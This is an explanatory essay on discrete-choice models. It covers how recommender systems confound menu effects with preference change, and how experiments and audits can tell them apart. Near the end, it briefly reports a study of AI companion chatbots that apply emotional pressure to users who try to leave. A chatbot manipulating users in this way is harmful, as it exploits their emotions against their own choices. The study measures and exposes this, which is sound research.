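The same effect can occur when both tastes and steering are weaker. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, imagine people choosing a pet. Three quarters are dog people, who choose a dog over a cat 75 per cent of the time, and the rest are cat people, who choose a dog 25 per cent of the time. Nobody wants a fish, but dog people see one on the menu three times in four and cat people only one time in four. The dog's share is then 50 per cent without the fish and 70 per cent with it. If everyone had seen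 the same menu, the dog's share would have been 62.5 per cent with or without the fish.

Selection can also hide a real menu effect. If Chiyo did make Aki more attractive but the platform showed Chiyo mostly to pizza lovers, Aki's share might be no higher on the longer feed than on the shorter one.

### Fixed rankings can produce any data

Wang proves that any set of choice frequencies, however strange, could come from people with fixed rankings if the menus they see depend on those rankings. The proof builds such a population:

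1. Take each combination of a menu and a choice in the records, such as the 60 travellers who picked X from the list of X, Y and D.
2. Replace those travellers with 60 people who rank X above every other hotel.
3. Suppose that the site shows these people that list and no other.
4. They will all pick X, as the records require. Doing the same for every other combination reproduces all the data.

A violation of regularity or of the Block-Marschak inequalities is therefore evidence against fixed rankings only if the menus were unrelated to tastes. Tomlinson and colleagues had already proved a similar result for people who each follow the Luce model. They did so by constructing a different kind of person for each menu.

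The theorem is limited in two ways. First, the invented site identifies everyone's favourite and acts on it without error, whereas a real site that steers people only slightly can produce only slight distortions. If the delivery platform guessed right 60 per cent of the time, the gap between the feeds would be 20 points instead of 80. Second, the theorem assumes one choice per person. If the same user ordered from Aki when Chiyo was on the feed and from Bella Napoli when it was not, no fixed ranking could explain both orders, whatever rule the platform followed.

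### Earlier choices also sort people

Menus can depend on preferences even when no algorithm assigns them. In the school example from Frick and colleagues, parents chose their school, and the private centre was ten points more popular at the school that also had a cheaper programme. Parents who find it hard to keep a child at home may have picked that school because it offered more alternatives.

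Suppose that 30 per cent of the school's parents pay for the centre now, and 40 per cent would if the cheaper programme closed. The programme has then lowered the centre's share by ten percentage points, although a direct comparison of the two schools suggests that it raised the share by ten.

The user's past orders on the delivery platform reflect her tastes, and the platform's rule uses those orders to determine what she sees next.

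### Bounds from how often each menu appeared

One remedy uses a number that analysts often discard, the share of people who saw each menu. In the delivery example each feed went to half the users, so the records divide them up like this:

| | Ordered from Aki | Ordered from Bella Napoli | Ordered from Chiyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the short feed | 5% | 45% | not offered |
| Saw the long feed | 45% | 5% | 0% |

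Both restaurants were on both feeds, so the 5 + 45 = 50 per cent of users who ordered from Aki must rank it above Bella Napoli. The other 50 per cent must rank Bella Napoli above Aki. If everyone saw the short feed, Aki's share would therefore be exactly 0.5.

If everyone saw the long feed, Aki's share would be between 0.45 and 0.5. The 45 per cent who chose Aki from the long feed would do so again, but the 5 per cent who chose Aki from the short feed might have preferred Chiyo, which they could not order from.

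The same reasoning works for any option x on any menu A. The share of people who would pick x from A is at least the proportion of all people who picked x from a menu containing everything in A. It is at most one minus the proportion who picked something else in A when x was available. Wang shows that these bounds are the narrowest the data can justify without assumptions about the assignment rule. The bounds also reveal steering, since between 90 and 100 per cent of the users who would pick Aki from the long feed saw that feed, compared with 50 per cent of all users.

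If we treat the 200 travellers who booked hotels in January and June as one population, the bounds imply that between 55 and 56 per cent of them rank X above Y. The share who would pick X from the three-hotel list is much less certain, between 30 and 55 per cent, because the January travellers never saw D. In a catalogue of thousands of songs, where few people see any given pair, the bounds would often be too wide to use.

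A more serious problem is that the method assumes fixed rankings. Wang presents the bounds as showing that Chiyo did nothing to raise Aki's share. But an extra option can never raise another option's share when rankings are fixed, so the method assumes this conclusion. If the platform had assigned the feeds at random and Chiyo were a powerful decoy, the records could have been identical, and so would the bounds. Such bounds can correct an estimate of an option's popularity, but they cannot test for a menu effect. They also cannot test for a change of preference, since pooling January with June assumes that nobody's preferences changed.

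### Several cities with one rule

Wang's other method gives exact answers by comparing places where tastes differ. Suppose the platform also operates in a second city. The table shows the percentage of each city's users who both saw the short feed and made each choice.

| | Saw the short feed and chose Aki | Saw the short feed and chose Bella Napoli |
|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 5% | 45% |
| City 2 | 6% | 36% |

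Let r be the probability that the platform shows the short feed to someone who would choose Aki from it, and s the probability for someone who would choose Bella Napoli. In City 1, the share of users who would choose Aki is then 0.05/r. Everyone would choose one restaurant or the other, so the shares in each city must add up to one:

0.05/r + 0.45/s = 1

0.06/r + 0.36/s = 1.

The only solution is r = 0.1 and s = 0.9. Aki's share in City 2 would therefore be 0.06/0.1 = 60 per cent if everyone there saw the short feed. Among the people who did see it, the share was only 14 per cent.

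The calculation assumes that the platform uses the same rule in both cities, which would be false if it were running an experiment in one of them. It also needs at least as many cities as menu options, and tastes must differ enough between cities. The rule must depend on a person's tastes only through the choice the platform expects her to make from that menu. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because a platform with a long order history might well treat two sushi lovers differently if one also likes pizza and the other likes burgers.

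In return, the method can detect problems that the bounds cannot. It estimates shares for each menu separately, so Aki's estimated share could be higher on the long feed than on the short one. Anyone confident about the assignment rule could treat that as evidence of a menu effect. Otherwise, as Wang notes, it shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false.

### Adjusting for what the system knew

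If the analyst can observe the traits that determined which menu each person saw, she can correct for them. Tomlinson and colleagues adapted two standard methods. One weights each choice by one divided by the probability that a person with those traits would see that menu. On the short feed, the 50 sushi lovers each had a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, so they count as 50/0.1 = 500 people. The 450 pizza lovers each had a 90 per cent chance, so they also count as 500. Aki's weighted share is 50 per cent on both the short and long feeds.

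Weighting works only if the analyst knows everything about the person that influenced the menu, and if everyone had some chance of seeing each menu. It also makes estimates noisier, since 100 of the 1,000 users here supply half the total weight. The alternative is to include people's traits in the model of how they choose, but those traits must then account for all relevant differences in taste, which is usually harder to believe.

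Tomlinson and colleagues applied these ideas to a survey of how people in San Francisco travel to work. Among 1,661 people who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72 per cent drove alone. Among 829 who could also cycle, 83 per cent drove alone. Adding cycling to the menu is unlikely to have made driving more attractive. The dataset's creators had inferred each person's menu from their circumstances, for example by listing driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. Models with menu effects fitted the data far better than models without them, but once the researchers took people's traits into account, the remaining improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), nor was it for shopping trips (p = 0.36). This doesn't rule out menu effects, but selection is the more plausible explanation for most of the pattern.

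In Expedia hotel searches, apparent menu effects remained after the same adjustment. The recorded traits, such as the number of children and the length of stay, are weak predictors of which hotels someone likes, so the researchers put more trust in weighting. Weighting made travellers look much less averse to high prices. When a site has already picked out hotels that suit a traveller, she may well take the cheapest, and a learner will then overestimate how much she cares about price. Weighting also reduced the menu effects involving price but did not remove them. Tomlinson and colleagues had no choices from random menus to check these results against.

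Without information about the people choosing, the two explanations can be impossible to separate. In one popular model of menu effects, each option raises or lowers the utility of the others. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the same formula also describes people whose tastes do not depend on the menu, if the analyst uses the menu as a clue to those tastes. The predictions are then identical whether seeing Chiyo makes Aki more attractive or the people who see Chiyo already tend to like Aki.

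A platform has an advantage over outside researchers because it knows its own rule for choosing recommendations. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, point out that a user's past behaviour affects her recommendations only through the system's predictions about her, so adjusting for those predictions is enough to break the feedback loop. Their method improved recommendations in simulations, but it treats each user's true preferences as fixed. An outside auditor would need the platform's logged predictions to use it.

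The same difficulty arises with reward models for chatbots when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of doctors, who ask specialised questions and like technical answers. A reward model trained on their judgements may learn that technical answers are better, even though only doctors prefer them.

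Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also simulated two groups of annotators. One judged answers by how helpful they were and mostly wrote requests for assistance. The other judged them by how harmless they were and mostly wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, three different reward models predicted its judgements on the other kind with just under 55 per cent accuracy, little better than chance. Accuracy improved as the groups' prompts overlapped more. The models were given each annotator's group, but this information about the relevant trait did not help much when some combinations of person and menu never occurred.

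Sometimes the analyst does not know the menus. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) shows that three or more choices per person can be enough to recover both the menus and how people choose from them, even if the menus are related to tastes. For example, someone who only ever buys two brands of cereal probably considers only those two. The method requires that each person's menu stay the same throughout, and that her choices be independent of one another given her menu and observed traits. A recommender that keeps learning violates the first condition because it changes the menus.

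### Random menus

Assigning menus at random solves this problem because people who see different menus then have the same tastes on average. It requires no model of tastes or knowledge of anyone's traits, and real menu effects remain visible. School lotteries happen to assign menus at random, which is why the parents who lost a place are so informative.

The drawback is that random recommendations are poor. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that engagement at Netflix would fall by 16 per cent if all its recommendations were random. A platform could instead give random recommendations to one user in a hundred, which would reduce engagement by about 0.16 per cent if the loss is proportional. But with so few users, noise becomes a problem again.

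Smaller changes can also be informative. To check their model, Zielnicki and colleagues ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more titles of one kind, such as films rather than series, and fewer of the rest. The disturbance was no greater than in Netflix's routine tests. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what they actually did. Such an experiment measures the effect of modest changes to the menu and provides less evidence about menus unlike any that Netflix normally shows.

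### Trends that a learning system creates

So far, the delivery platform has followed a fixed rule. Suppose instead that it starts with no information about who likes sushi, and its predictions improve each month. Each user's ranking stays the same, and the platform still shows the long feed to the users it predicts like sushi.

| Month | Correct guesses | Aki's share, long feed | Aki's share, short feed | Aki's share of all orders |
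|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

An analyst who knows about decoys might follow only the long feed, to keep the menu the same. She would see Aki rise from 50 to 90 per cent and might report that the city was acquiring a taste for sushi. A colleague who followed only the short feed would report the opposite. Holding the menu fixed removes menu effects, but a change in who sees the menu can still look like a change in preference.

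In this example, the opposite trends and the steady total reveal the menu effect because every feed contains both restaurants. A system that drops options can shift the total as well. Krauth and colleagues describe one user who likes drama and horror films and another who likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to recommend dramas first, both users rate them highly, so it recommends more dramas. In the records, the two users soon appear to have identical tastes. If they had watched a mixture of films before, one would also appear to have lost interest in horror and the other in science fiction.

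Some measures of changing preferences would record this as real change. *MEMOIR* (2026), which proposes a recommender for shifting tastes, gives each user a "preference drift" score. The score combines how much the mix of categories she engages with varies from one period to the next, how much her average rating varies, and how many items are new to her. None of these adjusts for what the site showed her, so a site that reorganised its recommendations could raise everybody's score. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) treats bias from feedback loops as separate from shifts in preference, because the bias can arise even when preferences don't change.

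A learning system can even create a trend when all users have the same tastes. Suppose that any user would order from a new restaurant with a probability of one half. The platform shows it to one user, and shows it to a second only if the first one orders. Half the time, the record ends with no orders from one showing. A quarter of the time it has one order from two showings, and a quarter of the time it has two from two. The recorded rate is on average

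½ × 0 + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 37.5 per cent,

although the true rate is 50. A lucky start leads to more showings, which tend to correct it, while an unlucky start is never corrected. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) studies this downward bias in algorithms that learn which options do best. If the platform later showed the restaurant to everyone, its recorded rate would climb towards 50 per cent, as if it were becoming more popular.

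Randomising menus once does not protect against what the system does afterwards. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's attempt to get people to stay up late less. For a week, the platform showed a randomly chosen group of users more videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent, and their overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

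Luo and colleagues suggest that the effect lasted because the campaign changed what the recommender showed. On their account, some users had liked celebrity videos all along, but the recommender had rarely shown them any and so had not detected their interest. The campaign provided that evidence, and the recommender went on showing them similar videos. If so, an auditor could easily mistake a lasting change in the menu for one in preference, since the groups were random and the effect outlasted the campaign. The persistence alone doesn't show which one changed, because a new taste for celebrities would also have led the recommender to show more of them. To find out whether tastes had changed, the experimenters would have to offer both groups the same videos after the campaign.

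## Comparisons that separate change over time from menu effects

Showing both groups the same videos is one of several comparisons an experimenter might need. The comparisons she needs depend on how a menu can affect a choice, and several models specify these effects exactly.

### Utilities that depend on the menu

The most permissive is the universal logit, which Daniel McFadden and colleagues proposed in 1977. It keeps the Luce formula but gives each option a separate utility for every menu:

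P(x | A) = exp(u(x | A)) / Σ exp(u(y | A)), where the sum runs over every option y in A.

This model can fit any set of choice probabilities above zero, because setting u(x | A) to ln P(x | A) makes the formula return the observed probability.

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, turned it into something that data can contradict. They split each utility into parts, as Richard Batsell and John Polking had done in a similar way in 1985. On a site with many hotels, X's utility on the June list is

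u(X | {X, Y, D}) = v(X) + v(X | Y) + v(X | D) + v(X | Y, D).

Here v(X) is X's base value, v(X | D) is how much the presence of D raises or lowers it, and v(X | Y, D) is any further effect of Y and D together. The Luce model includes only the base values. Seshadri and colleagues' context-dependent model adds the effects of single options but sets all joint effects to zero. With ten options, the Luce model has 9 free parameters, the context-dependent model 89 and the universal logit 4,097.

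An analyst needs menus of more than one size to estimate the context-dependent model. Choices from every pair and every menu of three are enough when there are more than three options. If people split 80, 10 and 10 per cent over three options, for example, the model is compatible with any choices from the pairs. A site that always lists ten hotels per page therefore can't estimate context effects from its records. Three hotels are too few to test the model, because the model and the choice probabilities on the four possible menus each have five free numbers, so the model can fit any set of choice probabilities.

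Seshadri and colleagues applied the model to surveys of 5,029 journeys to work and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco. They firmly rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives (p = 10⁻⁷), and their model predicted new choices better than a mixture of Luce models did. But Tomlinson and colleagues later traced most of the apparent menu effects in these surveys to differences between people who had different menus. The model also did well on a task where the menu is bound to matter, in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. For example, a beach is the odd one out when shown with two mountains, but not when shown with a mountain and another beach.

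Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let the menu change how much people care about each feature. For hotels that differ in price and distance, the weight on price would be

base weight + c₁ × (average price on the menu) + c₂ × (average distance on the menu),

with a similar formula for the weight on distance. That makes six numbers to estimate. Doing so takes at least three menus whose averages, plotted on a chart of price against distance, do not fall on one line. Three are enough if each also contains three hotels that do not fall on one line. In return, the model can predict the effect of a hotel that nobody has yet seen.

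Their clearest result comes from 5,000 people who each ranked ten kinds of sushi drawn at random from a hundred. People avoided oily sushi more when the menu had more of it (p = 0.0000015). Because the menus were random, they probably caused this effect. However, the model predicted new sushi choices no better than a plain logit. In 276,593 Expedia hotel searches, people minded high prices less when the listed hotels had more stars, and more when the hotels had better guest reviews. The site chose these lists, so the result for stars may arise because people who search for five-star hotels care less about price.

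Some of the largest apparent menu effects came from a survey about cars, in which trucks seemed more attractive when the menu contained more trucks, and vans when it contained more vans. This pattern led Tomlinson and Benson to check the survey's design, and they found that the researchers had shown people vehicles like the one each person already planned to buy. The apparent menu effect came from how the menus were assigned, which an influential earlier paper using the same data had not mentioned.

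Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid (2014), in *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model*, attribute menu effects to the order in which people notice things. A traveller considers hotels one at a time, starting with the most noticeable, and books each with its Luce probability until she has booked one. If she reaches the end of the list, she books nothing. Suppose she notices Y first, then X, then D, and their weights are 3, 1 and 1. Without D, she books Y 75 per cent of the time. She considers X the other 25 per cent of the time and books it on a quarter of those occasions, or about 6 per cent overall. With D on the list, Y's Luce probability falls to 60 per cent and X's to 20, so she considers X 40 per cent of the time and books it 8 per cent of the time overall. Adding D raises X's share because she books Y less often and so considers X more often.

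In this model, adding a third option always lowers the odds of choosing the hotel noticed first over the one noticed later, unless the traveller notices the third option after the first hotel and before the second. An analyst can therefore work out the order in which travellers notice the hotels by comparing choices between pairs with and without third options. The model also implies that no decoy can raise the share of the hotel people notice first, so if D helped X, a decoy for Y should fail. Echenique and colleagues fitted no new data, but they show that the model can reproduce published results. In one such experiment, in a British grocery shop, a cheap brand of baked beans rose from 19 to 33 per cent of choices when the researchers added a more expensive version of it.

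*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates menu effects with a neural network and lets the analyst limit how many other options may act jointly. The network fitted five real datasets better than the Luce model. On the San Francisco shopping trips, a version that let at most two other options act jointly did almost as well as one with no limit (1.5339 against 1.5331, where lower is better), so interactions among more options seem to matter little there.

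However, better predictions are weak evidence that menus influenced anyone. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated people whose menus tended to contain things they liked. As this tendency grew stronger, several models, including the Luce and context-dependent models, became better at predicting further choices from such menus and worse at predicting choices from random ones.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that choices reveal D's effect on X only relative to its effect on Y. This relative effect is the change in the log-odds of X over Y when D is added to the list, which is the number an auditor needs for the two hotels.

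### The two missing cells

None of these models includes the date. If utilities may vary freely with both menu and date, the same substitution, u_t(x | A) = ln P_t(x | A), fits every possible record, whether or not anyone's preferences changed. To learn anything from the record, we have to assume that some part of the utility stays the same across months or menus.

For X and Y, a simple way to do this is to write

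log-odds of X over Y = a + d × June + k × decoy + m × June × decoy,

where "June" is 1 in June and 0 in January, and "decoy" is 1 when D is on the list and 0 otherwise. The number a is the starting point in January. The shift by June on the two-hotel list is d, the effect of D in January is k, and m is how much that effect has changed by June.

| | X and Y listed | X, Y and D listed |
|---|---|---|
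| January | a = 0 (50 to 50) | a + k (unknown) |
| June | a + d (unknown) | a + d + k + m = 0.46 (60 to 38) |

The two observed cells identify only a and the sum d + k + m. Bookings from the two missing cells would identify d, k and m separately. The figures below for those cells are invented, but every row is consistent with what the site recorded. In each row, D gets 2 bookings in 100 when it is listed.

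| What happened | January with D: X, Y | June without D: X, Y | d | k | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers moved towards X | 49, 49 | 61, 39 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.01 |
| D favours X in both months | 60, 38 | 50, 50 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| D favours X only in June | 49, 49 | 50, 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Travellers moved towards X, and D favours X | 55, 43 | 55, 45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Travellers moved towards Y, but D strongly favours X | 70, 28 | 39, 61 | −0.45 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

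The last row is the most problematic for a value learner, because a Luce learner would estimate that travellers' liking for X was growing when it was actually falling.

By June the site can no longer add D to January's list, but it can still remove D for a random half of its June visitors. The bookings of visitors who don't see D identify d, and subtracting d from 0.46 gives k + m, the effect of D in June. This doesn't show whether D would have had the same effect in January. An auditor who is willing to assume so can set m to zero, and three cells are then enough. A feature-based model fitted to other hotels could even estimate k without the extra cell, but if the site had personalised those hotels' lists, the estimate might not measure the effect of decoys, just as the estimate for trucks did not.

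Estimating m also takes more data than estimating d, because m depends on all four cells. With 100 travellers in each cell, the standard error of m is about 0.4. The site would need about 600 travellers per cell to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an m of 0.46.

The value of d reflects everything that differed between the months apart from the list, including the weather, the travellers themselves and what they had read about the hotels, so a value above zero does not by itself show a lasting change of preference. One traveller's ranking has reversed only if a and a + d have opposite signs. The reversal should also appear on more than one menu, so a + k and a + d + k + m must have opposite signs too.

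### A fuller design

To remove the other explanations, an auditor has to plan ahead. Suppose she wants to know whether a site's personalised lists change what travellers want. She could proceed like this:

1. In January, she offers every participant the same set of probe menus, which are fixed menus that she will show again later. They include {X, Y} and several other pairs of hotels. For a random half of the participants, she adds a decoy to some of them.
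2. She then assigns participants at random to receive either the site's personalised lists or lists that take no account of their behaviour.
3. In June, she repeats the probe menus, again adding decoys at random.
4. For the next month, both groups see the same unpersonalised lists.
5. In July, she repeats the probe menus once more.

These are invented results for the two-hotel probe.

| Share choosing X over Y | January | June | July |
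|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised lists | 50% | 62% | 58% |
| Unpersonalised lists | 50% | 54% | 54% |

Personalisation did not cause the second group's rise to 54 per cent. It raised travellers' log-odds of choosing X by 0.33 in June, and a month later this effect had fallen by about half, to 0.16. The remaining half may be a lasting change.

Each part of the design removes an explanation but also depends on an assumption.

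| Part of the design | Explanation it removes | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of menus | The site showed different lists to different kinds of people | Those who drop out of one group resemble those who drop out of the other |
| Repeated probe menu | The list itself differed between dates | The hotels and the page mean the same to travellers on both dates |
| Several pairs | Travellers chose with more or less care | A change in care affects every pair alike |
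| Delay | A mood or a recent list was still affecting choices | Temporary effects fade within the delay |
| Comparison group | Season, news, age or the probes themselves changed choices | These affect both groups equally, and the groups do not influence each other |

The auditor needs several pairs to distinguish a change in noise from a change in susceptibility to decoys. Suppose the only change in June is that travellers choose more carefully, so that their noise scale halves and all their log-odds double. A decoy that moved X against Y by 0.23 in January would move it by 0.46 in June, and the auditor would find an m of 0.23, as if travellers had become more susceptible to decoys. The auditor could detect the mistake from the other pairs, because their log-odds would have doubled too.

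The auditor also has to decide which pairs to use. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) studies which menus an experiment must contain to identify a given set of preference types. Suppose two travellers rank hotels identically, except that they disagree about the order of the two they both like least. They make the same choice from any menu with a better hotel, so an experiment to tell them apart must include a menu with just those two. A site would rarely show that menu in normal use. If personalisation had reversed people's ranking of unpopular hotels, or of minority styles of music, the site's ordinary records might not show it.

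Even the full design doesn't distinguish a change of taste from a change of belief. If travellers learned from the personalised lists that X has quiet rooms, the difference between the groups could last for years even if their tastes hadn't changed. The auditor could give everyone the same detailed information about both hotels before the July probe, but some participants may still trust what they learned earlier.

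### Earlier menus that still influence choices

A probe menu holds the current options fixed, but people also compare those options with ones they saw before. Simonson and Tversky tested this in *Choice in Context* (1992). Participants first made three choices between personal computers, in which extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte for half of them and 50 cents per kilobyte for the other half. Everyone then faced the same two pairs, in which extra memory cost $2 per kilobyte. Of those who had seen the high price, 52 per cent chose more memory, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the low one.

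This might be sensible, because the earlier pairs gave some idea of the going rate for memory. The same explanation works less well for a second experiment, in which people chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs. Someone who knows what a book is worth to her has little reason to be influenced by earlier offers. One participant, drawn at random, would receive the gift they chose. In the final pairs, taking one more coupon meant giving up $10. When the earlier price had been $5 a coupon, 73 per cent chose the gift with more cash, but when it had been $15, only 47 per cent did.

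A single earlier choice was enough to shift the next one. In another version of the computer experiment, with about 110 people in each group, 62 per cent chose more memory after one pair in which it was expensive, compared with 32 per cent after one pair in which it was cheap. The difference in log-odds is 1.24, nearly three times the total shift in hotel choices between January and June. If a site showed travellers one overpriced central hotel just before the June probe, it could produce a larger apparent change of preference than the one the auditor was investigating.

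Contrast with the previous screen is temporary, like a mood, and the auditor can deal with it by showing everyone the same screens before each probe. Earlier menus can also affect how people learn what things are worth, which is harder to undo. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, separated these two effects. Their 98 participants repeatedly learned the values of three coloured coins, measured in dots. The best coin was worth 50 or 55 dots, the next one 5 fewer, and the worst either 18 or 40. Participants estimated each coin's value and then chose, sometimes among all three coins and sometimes between only two.

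People chose between the two better coins in the same way whether or not the worst coin was available. But the worst coin had already affected the estimates they made before choosing. When it was worth 40 dots, they gave lower values to both of the better coins. The effect on the gap between those two values was weak on average and went in opposite directions for different people, so this is not the usual decoy effect. It does show that an inferior option can still have an influence after it is removed.

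Other experiments have taught people about options in fixed pairs and then asked them to choose between options from different pairs. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* used some pairs that paid €1 and others that paid 10 cents. An option that paid 10 cents three times in four was the better one of its pair but was worth only 7.5 cents on average, while one that paid €1 a quarter of the time was the worse one of its pair but was worth 25 cents. Anyone who remembers only which option was better in its pair will choose the 7.5-cent option over the 25-cent one. The study found that adapting to each pair helped people to learn but led to irrational preferences later.

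*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* found a sign of the same kind of learning among 561 people in several countries. They picked the better option about 80 per cent of the time, whether it was worth an average of 5 units more than the other option or only half a unit more.

It is much less clear how long such biases last. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* reports that people preferred an option they had seen alongside a poor one to another that had been rewarded just as often. In the second half of the test, a slight bias remained in one experiment (p = 0.025), and the evidence was marginal in the other (p = 0.065). In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, about two thirds of participants showed a similar bias the first time they saw the new pair of options, but the bias was not statistically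 significant when averaged over four presentations. These tests followed a short period of learning, so they give little idea of how much bias would remain after months of using a booking site.

If biases of this kind fade through experience rather than time, a delay weakens them only if people keep making choices during it. A traveller who stays away from the site for a month may still make her old comparisons when she returns. This is a reason to have both groups keep using the site, with the same lists, in the month before the July probe.

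In the hotel example, carry-over makes the missing June cell ambiguous. Suppose D was on the list from February to May, and the auditor removes it in June. The table gives X's share of the bookings that go to either X or Y, assuming nobody's preferences have changed for any reason other than carry-over.

| Lists from February to May | June list | If only the current list matters | If only earlier lists matter |
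|---|---|---|---|
| Without D | X and Y | 50% | 50% |
| Without D | X, Y and D | 61% | 50% |
| With D | X and Y | 50% | 61% |
| With D | X, Y and D | 61% | 61% |

An auditor who has only the travellers in the last two rows will see in the right-hand column that X keeps its lead when D disappears. She will attribute the whole shift to d and conclude that D did not cause any of it. To find out whether D did, she has to randomise the earlier lists as well as the June list. The test of whether seeing another brand of milk affected later purchases used the same idea, but required the first week's shares to stay the same.

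Both columns are realistic. In another of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, everyone first studied five microwave ovens from a catalogue. One group then chose between an Emerson and a Panasonic, and 43 per cent took the Panasonic. A second group could also choose a larger Panasonic with a smaller discount, and 60 per cent of them took the first Panasonic. Since both groups had already seen all the ovens, the difference came from the current menu. When people chose between coins whose values they had learned through experience, only the earlier menus affected their choices.

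If travellers who once saw D keep choosing X for as long as anyone checks, with the same lists, information and recent screens as everyone else, then D has changed their preference. Their past experience doesn't have to match other travellers' for this to count as a lasting preference change. The menu effect and the preference change are then two stages of one process, and the auditor can only report how much of the effect remains after each delay. The exception is a traveller who chooses X only because D gave her a wrong idea of what hotels cost, which does not count as a preference change.

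### Why no probe menu is neutral

The pair {X, Y} is itself a menu, so choices from it are not automatically the best evidence of what people really want. People rarely book a hotel from a list of two. If travellers normally choose from twenty hotels, their choices from twenty may matter more to them, even though decoys and page order affect those choices. An auditor who uses only pairs could also miss a system that had made people more susceptible to decoys.

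How a menu is presented can also affect choices, so a probe menu that shows the same three hotels but adds a badge to one of them is a different probe. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* studies choices in which the options stay the same and only labels such as "bestseller" change. In its basic model, a label adds some amount to an option's utility, which can differ from person to person but is never negative. As with added options, this limits how far a product's share can fall. If labelling either of two rivals cuts the product's share from 70 to 45 per cent, labelling both should leave it with at least 20 per cent. If it keeps only 10 per cent, the labels have some effect beyond adding value to the products that carry them.

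Two groups can also see an identical probe differently. If the personalised lists were full of expensive central hotels, Y's price will look reasonable to that group and high to the other. The comparison group doesn't remove this difference, because the system's own lists created it. Changing the prices in the probe wouldn't reliably remove it either, because Simonson and Tversky found the contrast effect even when the trade-offs in both sets of earlier options lay on the same side of the trade-off in the final pair. Showing both groups the same set of hotels just before the probe should weaken the contrast, but that set will also influence everyone's answers.

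The January probe may itself change the June answers. Travellers may remember what they chose in January and repeat it, or come to like a hotel slightly more because they chose it, as the corrected free-choice experiments suggest. The auditor can measure this effect by leaving a random part of each group out of the January probe and comparing their June answers with everyone else's. She also has to keep the probe answers away from the recommender. Otherwise, it may use a traveller's choice of X in January to show them more hotels like X until June.

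Every probe pushes choices in some direction, so it helps to use several that push in different directions and to fix them in advance. One probe could include a decoy that resembles X, and another a decoy that resembles Y. X's odds against Y should rise on both probes if travellers have come to prefer X, but rise on the first and fall on the second if they have become more susceptible to decoys. A contrast effect left over from months of personalised lists could still raise X's odds on both, so the auditor would have to repeat the two probes after both groups had used the same lists for some time.

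## Measuring manipulation

An auditor who knows how far travellers' choices have moved may still not know whether the site manipulated anyone. A site can get people to choose an option in several ways, and not all of them change what people prefer.

Suppose a traveller picks hotel X over hotel Y 40 per cent of the time, and the booking site earns more from X. The site could change her preference between the hotels, or leave it unchanged and add a decoy that makes X look like good value. It could also exploit the noise in her choices by asking whether she is sure whenever she picks Y, and showing her both hotels again. If her second answer doesn't depend on her first, she ends up with X 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent of the time. In the table, we assume that the other two tactics also raise her rate of choosing X to 64 per cent.

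| What the site does | X's share of final bookings | X's share when an auditor offers X and Y once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% |
| Changes her preference | 64% | 64% |
| Adds a decoy | 64% | 40% |
| Asks again when she picks Y | 64% | 40% |

If the site asked up to five times, she would end up with X 92 per cent of the time. The tactic fails on someone who always picks Y, unless she gives in to stop the questions. Companion chatbots can put similar pressure on users who try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers showed 1,186 Americans an exchange in which a user says goodbye and the chatbot replies, in some versions, with emotional pressure or a hint that the user will miss out. The experiment measured how manipulative the reply seemed and whether people would stop using the app, so it doesn't show how often such pressure works.

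A perfect measure of lasting preference change would flag only the site that changed the traveller's preference. It would not flag a site that used decoys or nagging to take 24 bookings in every hundred away from Y. Because real measures infer preferences from choices, they can also count a decoy's effect as a change in taste, as the Luce learner did. A before-and-after comparison can also miss a system that stops people from changing. Someone who would have tired of gambling videos by June may still like them because the site kept showing them to her, so her preferences in January and June will look the same.

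### Predicting how a recommender will change people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before a company deploys it. The company has records of the slates (lists of items) that it showed each user and of what the user picked, but no record of her preferences. The method has five steps:

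1. Assume a choice model, which gives the probability that a user with certain preferences picks each item from a slate. Carroll and colleagues use the logit model.
2. Train a neural network to turn a user's past slates and choices into a probability distribution over her current preferences.
3. Put that distribution and her next slate into the choice model to predict what she will pick. Adjust the network until it gives high probability to the items that users actually picked.
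4. To test a new recommender, let it choose a slate for a simulated user, draw her choice from the predicted probabilities, add both to her history, and repeat. The average over many such futures is the predicted path of preferences.
5. Predict the path under a recommender that picks items at random, and measure the distance between the two paths.

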